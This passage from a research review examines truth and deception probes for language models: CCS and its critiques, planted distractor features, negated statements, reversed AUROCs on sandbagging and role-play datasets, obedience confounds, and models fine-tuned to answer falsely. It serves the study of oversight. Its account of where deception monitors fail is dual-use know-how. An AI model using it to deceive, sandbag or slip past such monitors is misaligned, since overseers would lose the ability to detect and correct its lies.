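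Roger also found that the CCS loss on test questions was sometimes higher than the 0.20 that a constant answer would give, even though accuracy was high. For example, a probe with p⁺ = 0.95 and p⁻ = 0.9 assigns a high probability to both "yes" and "no" being right, and its loss is 1.53. Its answer is still "yes", because the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is 0.525. A probe can therefore reproduce the accuracy without having the property the method was built to find. Burns and colleagues had at most 600 training questions per dataset, compared with 1,024 numbers in each UnifiedQA activation and 4,096 in GPT-J's, so overfitting isn't surprising. Roger recommends more data or a stronger penalty on large weights.

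### The reply from a CCS author

One of the CCS authors replied in the comments and accepted most of the findings, including that future work should use random probes as a baseline. But the author pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four-fifths of the errors, and considered the test loss less important because an unsupervised method can always include new questions in its training data. The second point is a fair defence of the accuracy, since training without labels can't leak the answers. It doesn't support the claim that CCS finds a direction with the logical structure of truth, because the probe has that structure only on the questions it was fitted to.

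The author also argued that the 20 directions might all sort statements the same way, in which case it wouldn't matter which one CCS found. They must at least sort these datasets similarly, because two probes that are each 91% accurate can disagree on at most 18% of the questions. But CCS is meant for questions that people can't answer, and the directions could agree on sentiment and general knowledge without agreeing on those.

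The author took the removal experiment as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature, which seems too hopeful. In the example with two numbers, the first could stand for truth and the second for how often people repeat a claim. If the two are correlated in the dataset, removing the diagonal still cancels both. Several commenters made the related point that the result follows largely from linear algebra and would hold for many kinds of data.

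The number of truth-like features matters because Burns hoped to use the method to recover beliefs that go beyond human knowledge. Part of the argument in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022) was that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so a little extra information would identify the right one. With exactly 20 candidates, five well-chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough in principle. Roger replies that combinations of the 20 often also work, which raises the requirement to at least 20 answers. In either case, someone has to know the right answer to questions on which the candidates disagree.

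### Planting a different feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, begin by showing that a probe can get a perfect CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. Let h = 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero.

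Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers imperfect probes. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 for a question, replacing these with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses its answer and leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The confidence term would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, so they use a corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike. Reversing answers on chosen questions can turn any probe into any other classifier without changing this loss.

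The theorems don't prove that CCS will find such a probe. A linear probe may be unable to compute whether a question has an even number of words. So Farquhar and colleagues planted features in the data to see what CCS would find. They mainly used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained CCS from 50 random starting points in each experiment.

In the simplest experiment, half the prompts about film reviews ended with the added word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50% for CCS, PCA and a clustering method. PCA, clustering and many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts by the added word, with 100% accuracy.

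A probe that simply detected "Banana" would not have a low loss, because both texts in a pair contain the word and would get the same probability. The probe has to detect a combination, such as "Banana" with "positive" or "Shed" with "negative". Normalisation removes the separate effect of "positive" and "negative", but not this combination. (It is an XOR, the kind of feature that Marks tested in the post about accuracies below 50%.)

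The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe might only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that CCS missed the sentiment, but doesn't establish that it found a representation of what Alice believes.

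In a third experiment, the prompt contained examples in which Alice named the topic of a text correctly unless the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't give her opinion of the new text. When the new text was about a company, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, but they remained accurate on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answer.

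Logistic regression worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answers. CCS failed because another feature was more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that normalisation removes the most prominent difference within a pair, and that CCS then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge.

Results from datasets with planted words like "Banana" may not apply to real datasets. Farquhar and colleagues partly answer this objection with an experiment on TruthfulQA that had no planted features. Adding an instruction to interpret each question literally improved accuracy, especially for PCA and clustering. They argue that this instruction shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge. But Burns and colleagues had said that CCS works only if the model is actively evaluating whether the text is true, and an instruction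 to be literal might cause it to do so. Sensitivity to the prompt is therefore weaker evidence against CCS than the results with planted features.

### CCS since 2023

Schouten and Bloem (2025) kept the idea behind CCS but rewrote its optimisation as an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution, and got accuracies similar to the original's. Because this solution doesn't depend on a random starting point, it should remove the variation between runs that Farquhar and colleagues saw. That variation can be large. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), only 70 of 100 CCS runs reached 90% on generic questions, and even the directions from those runs could still shift after a long conversation.

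CCS is also no longer the most accurate unsupervised method. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports 67% for CCS on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 77% for a newer method. On TruthfulQA the figures were 63% and 90.9%. The comparison gave CCS an advantage by using the layer and sign that gave it the highest accuracy. But higher accuracy on labelled questions doesn't show that the newer method finds knowledge either.

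In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with less artificial distractions. Roger is a co-author, and the baselines include the random probe he had recommended. The researchers added features such as punctuation, verb tense and sycophancy to GSM8K solutions, uncorrelated with correctness, and performance fell most for the most prominent features. On LIAR, a dataset of political claims, most methods identified a claim's political leaning better than its truth, even though the prompt was about truth. Combining several PCA directions avoided this on LIAR but not on a second dataset, where the distraction was toxic language.

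These results support Farquhar and colleagues' main conclusion, using a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and more natural data. Unsupervised methods do well on ordinary GSM8K, so a researcher who reproduced only that result would not see the failures.

### True or merely likely?

Even a supervised probe's accuracy can lead to the wrong conclusion. A language model learns to predict text, so it must represent how probable a statement is, and true statements are often more probable than false ones. A probe that detects probability could therefore be mistaken for one that detects truth.

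The February 2024 comparison of eight probe methods used TruthfulQA to check whether probes were only measuring likelihood. A probe that did so should prefer the dataset's common misconceptions and score badly. Of the probes that recovered more than 80% of the achievable accuracy on other datasets, 94.6% appeared to measure something more than likelihood. Many of these probes differ only in their layer or fitting method, so they aren't independent and provide less evidence than their number suggests.

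Commenters also doubted the labels. One question is "Are you conscious?", and the answer marked as correct is that the speaker is an AI and doesn't know. A probe could agree with such a label because it tracks what an AI assistant ought to say.

Marks suggested negated statements as a cleaner test. "The city of Baghdad is not in Iraq" is false, but it pairs two closely associated names, so a model may assign it a higher probability than the true statement "The city of Baghdad is not in China." For Llama-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was −0.63 on the negated city statements and −0.89 on the negated Spanish translations.

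If log probabilities follow bell curves of equal width for true and false statements, a probe that labelled the more probable half as true would be right only 21% of the time on the first dataset and 3% on the second. Truth probes often did well on both, so likelihood alone can't explain their accuracy.

Reproducing a probe's accuracy doesn't settle whether the probe measures truth or what people believe to be true. Everyone who knows where Baghdad is would label the city statements the same way, so this dataset can't distinguish the two. Marks and the comparison's author agreed that negation doesn't solve this problem, and the author wasn't confident that TruthfulQA does.

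### Decodable or used?

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) notes that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but that the model may not use it when producing text. Suppose a model stores whether a statement is true in two components of the activation, but its later layers use only the first. A probe that reads the second can be 100% accurate, even though changing that component will never change the model's answer.

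Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment according to the conclusion each can support:

| Experiment | What the researcher does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predicts a property from the activations | The two go together |
| Manipulation | Changes the activations and observes the behaviour | A causal effect |
| Termination | Suppresses the activity that the probe found | Whether the model needs it |
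| Recovery | Removes a concept entirely, then restores only that activity | Whether it is sufficient |

The accuracies of CCS and the other probes discussed so far are correlations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early termination experiment by Elazar and colleagues, who found a direction with a linear probe, removed it from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed.

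Removing a probe's direction doesn't necessarily remove the information. When Roger removed the CCS direction, other probes could still read the answers with 91% accuracy. If a model's behaviour stayed the same after the removal, the model might be ignoring the information or reading it from another direction. The CCS author agreed that the method is a poor choice for removal experiments. Removing the difference between class averages is a better test, and researchers can check that it worked by training a new probe on what remains.

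A change in behaviour can also mislead, because a large enough edit will damage any model. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, controlled for this by comparing edits of equal size and checking that the output stayed coherent. They studied a published truth probe for Gemma 2 9B and used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's behaviour.

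Removing features that the probe and the model shared changed the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. Removing the probe-only features mostly disturbed the probe's own reading. So this probe contains some of what the model uses, but its weights don't show which part. The result covers one probe and one model, and it depends on the autoencoder having found meaningful features.

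The way a researcher fits a probe can also determine whether its direction has any effect on the model. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares two ways to fit a probe that predicts a number, ordinary least squares and ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. Both kinds of probe could read the target from the activations. But in a small transformer and in Llama-2-7B, changing the activations along the least-squares direction had no real effect on the model's behaviour, while changing them along the ridge direction did.

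This happens because least squares divides each direction's covariance with the target by that direction's variance. Suppose one direction has variance 100 and covariance 5, while another, uncorrelated with the first, has variance 0.01 and covariance 0.05. If the target has variance 1, each explains a quarter of it. Least squares gives them weights of 0.05 and 5, so the probe points almost entirely along the second. Moving an activation 10 units along the probe then shifts the first direction by only 0.1, a hundredth of its standard deviation. If the model uses only the first direction, its output barely changes.

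A ridge penalty that adds 1 to each variance makes both weights about 0.05. The same 10-unit move now shifts the first direction by about 7, or 0.7 standard deviations. The ridge probe is less accurate, explaining about a quarter of the target's variance while least squares explains half, but it is the one that would change the model's behaviour. However, *Pretty Linear Liars* gave its ridge probes an advantage by using the penalty with the best intervention effect. A researcher who chose the penalty by accuracy alone might still get a direction that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

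## Does a pass on easy tasks carry over to other data?

Researchers usually want to use a probe on data they can't label, which may look quite different from the data the probe was trained on. Transfer is how well a probe trained on one dataset performs on another. A probe can pass every check on its own dataset and still transfer badly. One early demonstration of this involved only adding the word "not".

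### Statements with "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and false statements in six sets, on topics such as animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained small neural networks on the activations for five topics and tested them on the sixth. The probes did well on this transfer test. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on the 30B version of LLaMA, with a seventh dataset about capital cities. The best of ten probes scored between 69% and 97% on the topic left out of training, depending on the topic and layer.

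They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows accuracies on scientific facts at three late layers:

| Layer | Original facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

About half the negated statements are true, so the probes in the third column did worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would give a negated statement the same answer as the original, so it would be right only where it had been wrong about the original, which is 19% of the time at layer 52. The actual 37.3% would result if the probe ignored "not" in about 70% of the statements and handled it properly in the rest, although other mixtures of errors could give the same accuracy.

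For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all seven original datasets and 550 negated statements about companies. The training data included every fact in its original form and many examples of negation, but the probes still reached only 60% accuracy at best.

The original probes may have learned a property such as "true and contains no negation". On data without negation, this property gives the same labels as truth, so accuracy on that data can't show which of the two a probe learned. Levinstein and Herrmann list other candidates, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and can be easily verified online". Better training data can rule out some of these, but the last is hard to rule out because researchers can only train on statements whose truth they know, and nearly all of those are easy to verify.

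Later work made progress on negation. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) report 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements and 95% on more complex lies. Samuel Marks reported that training probes on both ordinary and negated statements in Llama-2-13B helped them transfer to other negated datasets but usually made transfer to ordinary statements slightly worse.

### Recovered accuracy

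The most encouraging transfer results come from the February 2024 comparison of probe methods. Its author tested all 1,440 probes (8 methods × 18 datasets × 10 layers) on every dataset. Some datasets are harder than others, so the author reported recovered accuracy, which is

R = (probe's accuracy on the target dataset) / (accuracy of the best probe trained on the target dataset)

Probes on the early layers transferred poorly. From layer 13 onward, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the reference accuracy on average. The best probe, a difference-in-means probe at layer 21 trained on encyclopedia entries, recovered 92.8%.

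The weakness of this measure is that guessing already scores 50% here, and the formula doesn't subtract it. If the reference is low, even a useless probe recovers most of it:

| Reference accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Share of the gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 81% | 61% |
| 75% | 61% | 81% | 44% |
| 62% | 50% | 81% | 0% |

All three probes would count as recovering more than 80%, but the last one is guessing. This can happen on any dataset where the best probe scores below 62.5%. A commenter asked whether the measure favoured ineffective probes. The author replied that the reference accuracies had looked sensible. The post doesn't list them all, so readers can't work out how much this affects the 36%.

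The 92.8% is safer. If every reference were 85%, it would correspond to an accuracy of about 79%, or 83% of the possible gain over guessing. However, the author picked this probe from the 1,440 by comparing their accuracies on validation examples from the other datasets. Someone with labels for only one dataset would have had to pick a method and a layer some other way, although the author found that similar choices did nearly as well.

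The 18 datasets are also less varied than they might seem. When the author grouped them by how well probes transferred between them, the groups matched the three papers the datasets came from. Datasets from the same paper tend to share a prompt format, so some of the good transfer may have depended on that format.

### Deception probes on smaller models

The researcher who recomputed Apollo's AUROCs got much worse results in August 2026. For each of five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the researcher trained one probe on each of Apollo's Roleplaying, insider-trading and sandbagging datasets and tested it on the other two.

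On held-out examples from the training dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Over the 30 transfers to a different dataset, it was 0.468. Probes trained on Roleplaying and tested on sandbagging did worst:

| Model | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.273 |

These five transfers are one consistent reversal, and they pull the overall mean down. The other 25 average 0.52, only slightly better than chance.

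A fault in reading the sandbagging replies probably doesn't explain the failed transfer. Probes trained on sandbagging scored 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out sandbagging replies, so the code must have extracted something useful from them. When transfer fails, it helps to train a probe on the target dataset, because a low score there would point to a problem in the code or the data. The researcher also noticed that probes scored almost perfectly even on the 1B model, which suggests that they were using a shortcut in the dataset.

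The results are compatible with Apollo's AUROCs, which came from a different model and a probe trained on simple facts. The smaller models also processed replies generated by Apollo's 70B model. The Roleplaying and sandbagging replies differ in format as well as in the kind of deception. The follow-up on pooling showed how much the reversal depended on which tokens the probe averaged.

In 2025, Kirch and colleagues studied how training on off-policy data, meaning text the model didn't write itself, affects probes for eight kinds of behaviour. When the subject matter changed between training and testing, deception probes lost more AUROC than probes for any other behaviour. This fits the August results, although a change of subject is only one of the differences between Roleplaying and sandbagging.

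### Why a reversed ranking is worse than chance

A probe with an AUROC of 0.157 separates the two classes fairly well but ranks them backwards. The activations therefore contain a strong pattern that correlates with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other.

For a monitor, an AUROC of 0.157 is more dangerous than no signal at all. Suppose a developer sets the threshold so that the probe flags 10% of honest replies. A probe with an AUROC of 0.5 would also catch about 10% of the deceptive ones. With an AUROC of 0.157, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, deceptive replies score on average 1.42 standard deviations below honest ones. The probe then catches only 0.3% of the deceptive replies, about one-thirtieth of what flagging 10% of replies at random would catch.

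A developer who knows that the probe's sign is wrong can easily reverse it. If the AUROC is 0.21, comparing five separate pairs of honest and deceptive replies would reveal the right sign 93% of the time. But the comparison requires labelled examples from the new data, and the reversed probe would fail on data where it had worked before.

An average over several datasets can hide reversals, as can an average over repeated runs of LAT, so it makes sense to report results for each pair of datasets separately.

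### The sign can change with the model

Kumar did this for four sizes of Gemma 3, using three datasets. In the first, a prompt tells the model either to answer factual questions honestly or to give false answers deliberately. The second contains role-play, and the third comes from MASK, where the model contradicts what it appears to believe. Every probe scored at least 0.98 on its own dataset. The AUROCs on the others were:

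| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed lies | MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | Instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| MASK | Instructed lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| MASK | Role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

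The second row makes it hard to correct a reversed probe by a fixed rule, because the ranking is reversed in three models but mostly right in the 12B one, even though all four belong to the same family. In the fourth row, the score falls from 0.854 to 0.222 as the model grows. Transfer also depends on which dataset the probe is trained on. In the 12B model, a probe trained on role-play scores 0.859 on instructed lies, but one trained on instructed lies scores 0.443 on role-play.

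Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more separate as models grow. The table supports this only weakly, since the average of the six transfers rises from 0.53 to 0.55 to 0.58 across the three smaller models and falls only in the largest, to 0.42. In Llama-2, Marks found the opposite trend for truth probes, which transferred better in larger models.

Another possible cause is that each probe reads the layer that was best for its training dataset. Kumar tested this by retraining the 12B and 27B probes at the target dataset's best layer, and found no improvement. But the 27B model's average before retraining is 0.602 in this analysis and 0.418 in the table. Kumar doesn't explain the difference, so this evidence against the layer as the cause needs checking.

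Kumar also gives a reason to expect poor transfer from instructed lies. Between 29% and 41% of the replies in the deceptive class contained the right answer, because the model had failed to lie. The 27B probe scored 1.000 on successful lies and 0.998 on failed ones, so it seems to have learned to detect the effect of the instruction, whether or not the reply was false. That is enough for a near-perfect score on this dataset, but most other datasets don't include the instruction.

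### The same questions in another style

A much smaller change can also make a probe fail. Kumar kept the factual questions and the instructions to be honest or deceptive, but asked the model to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. The score of the 27B model's probe fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485. The 4B model's probe did best on these styled answers, with an average of 0.759.

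Kumar then added replies in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The new probe for the 27B model averaged 0.983 on the styles it hadn't seen, about 0.5 higher than the ordinary probe in the first experiment. Most of that gain didn't come from the extra data, because the ordinary probe in the second experiment, trained without the extra styles, averaged 0.921 on the same four styles. Kumar attributes the ordinary probe's improvement to reading layer 34 instead of layer 27. If so, the change of layer accounts for 0.436 of the gain and the extra training data for 0.062.

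Probes at both layers scored nearly perfectly on ordinary replies. A researcher who chose between the layers by accuracy on the training dataset would have had no sign that only one probe's accuracy would collapse when the style changed.

### Honesty or obedience?

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, propose an explanation for some reversals. They tested eight earlier probes on Llama-3.3-70B, the model Apollo designed its own for. Their dataset has 15 personas who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The model answered each question once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, so one answer was true and the other false.

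Most of the probes separated true answers from false ones well. But every false answer came with a persona prompt and every true one with the standard prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore used the persona prompt for both. In a further test, they paired correct answers that broke an instruction with wrong answers that followed it. A typical item asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the candidate answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

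| Probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's, trained on facts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo's, trained on role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Trained on plain and negated statements in chats | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

(AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones.)

A single probe can produce such different results if its score responds to both truth and obedience. Suppose a true answer raises the score by 1 standard deviation and an obedient answer raises it by 2. When the true answers are also the obedient ones, as they might be in the training data, the classes are 3 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is 0.98. When all the answers are equally obedient, the gap is 1 and the AUROC falls to 0.76. When the false answers are the obedient ones, the probe still responds to truth, but obedience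 has the larger effect, so the gap is −1 and the AUROC is 0.24.

The new probe was trained on data designed to break this link. Besides plain and negated statements, the data included yes-or-no questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, so that true answers were disobedient. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on personas is stronger evidence that it carries over to other data, since its training data included no persona examples.

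Obedience can't be the only problem. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" did almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, yet scored 0.171 on the personas. No one has tested whether obedience explains the reversal from Roleplaying to sandbagging in the August 2026 study.

Von Klinski and colleagues label an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. But as they acknowledge, a model that plays a flat-earther on request isn't clearly deceiving anyone, so ignoring its claims may not be a failure for a deception probe. This objection doesn't apply to a probe meant to detect truth.

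### Models trained to answer falsely

In most of these studies, it is hard to tell whether the model encodes the right answer and what a reversed probe detects. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models for which both are largely known. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained Bob.

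Mallen and colleagues trained eight base models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. In the addition dataset, for example, the model judges whether a sum is correct. It should accept 23 + 45 = 68 as Alice, but as Bob it should reject that and accept 23 + 45 = 78, because Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the right answer.

The models' activations evidently still contained the right answers when the models answered as Bob. A probe trained with correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.862 on Bob's prompts, compared with 0.867 on Alice's. Mallen and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained only on Alice's prompts would find the right answers in Bob's, using the questions on which Alice and Bob disagree. On those questions, an AUROC of 1 means that the probe follows the truth, and 0 means that it follows what the model is about to say.

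Probes on middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. In this experiment, a reversed ranking at a late layer therefore means that the probe is following the model's output rather than the truth.

The more demanding test changed the difficulty as well. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For addition, difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number. This imitates a case where people can check the easy answers but not the hard ones. They measured success as

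performance gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor is that of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts. Averaged over models and datasets, the ceiling was 0.87 and the floor 0.53. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79, or about 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the training questions weren't restricted to easy ones. Training only on easy questions therefore reduced recovery, but the probe still extracted most of the model's information about the hard ones.

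Subtracting the floor avoids the main weakness of recovered accuracy, since a probe that only matches the floor gets zero. But when the floor and ceiling are close, small differences in AUROC produce extreme percentages. On the capitals dataset, the floor and ceiling were 0.89 and 0.93, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 gets −100%. On the authors dataset, both round to 0.64, and the results for different methods ranged from −2,380% to 538%. Mallen and colleagues averaged the AUROCs before calculating the overall ratio, which keeps these two datasets from dominating it.

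For supervised probes, a high AUROC on the training questions, which were Alice's easy ones, was a poor guide to transfer. Some of the probes that scored well there also did well on Bob's hard questions, while others followed his mistakes. For CCS and a related unsupervised method, scores on the two sets of questions were closely related, but both methods were less accurate.

Mallen and colleagues therefore needed a rule for choosing a layer without looking at Bob's questions. They took the earliest layer whose advantage over chance was at least 95% of the best layer's. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.98, the rule picks the first layer with an AUROC of at least 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.956. The rule tends to pick middle layers, which come before the model's planned output begins to dominate.

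The wording of the prompt also mattered. On Mistral 7B, the average gap recovered fell from 63% with one template per dataset to 41% with a mixture of at least ten. It rose back to 61% when every template ended with the same question about whether the statement was factually correct. A shared ending may also have helped transfer between some datasets in the February 2024 comparison.

Mallen and colleagues also tested a way to detect when a probe is being used on unfamiliar data. They collected the probes' outputs at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual each new set of outputs was by comparison. For supervised probes, this measure separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.94, without using any examples from Bob. It can flag cases where the model may not be answering truthfully, but it can't supply the right answer.

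These models are easier to study than one that deceives for a purpose, because Bob follows a simple rule and his name appears in the prompt. The main experiments also used a light form of fine-tuning that changes relatively little of the model. That doesn't explain the good results, since full fine-tuning lowered the average gap recovered only from 56% to 53%. But a model that had learned over long training to hide what it knows might store the information differently.

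### Do the good and bad results conflict?

Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. The February 2024 comparison mostly compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so anything the two answers shared, such as topic or question length, canceled out. The August 2026 study ranked whole dialogues against one another, so differences in these features affected the scores.

Suppose the noise in a probe's scores for individual answers has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that right answers score 2 points higher than wrong ones on average, and that each question shifts the scores of both its answers by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. The probe then has 92% accuracy when comparing two answers to the same question, but an AUROC of only 0.74 when ranking answers to different questions.

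Shared variation weakens a ranking but can't reverse it, so it doesn't explain the AUROCs near 0.2. Recovered accuracy isn't the whole explanation either, since the August study's 0.468 is only 52% of its same-dataset score of about 0.9.

The choice of test data matters at least as much. The probe that Natarajan and colleagues trained with Apollo's instructions scored 0.374 on MASK's known facts, but 0.984 on a game where the prompt openly tells the model to lie. Researchers who tested the same probe on more datasets like the game would have concluded that it was reliable.

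The probes in the two studies were also meant to detect different things. In the February 2024 comparison, the target was whether a piece of text was correct. In the August study, it was whether the model was deceiving someone, which can depend on the speaker's role, the instructions and the incentive to lie. The personas allow a comparison on one model and one set of answers. With both answers under the persona prompt, the probe trained on plain and negated statements scored 0.885, while Apollo's fact-trained deception probe scored 0.438. Both were trained on simple facts, but the first probe's labels depended on whether the statement was true, and the second's on whether the prompt had called for honesty.
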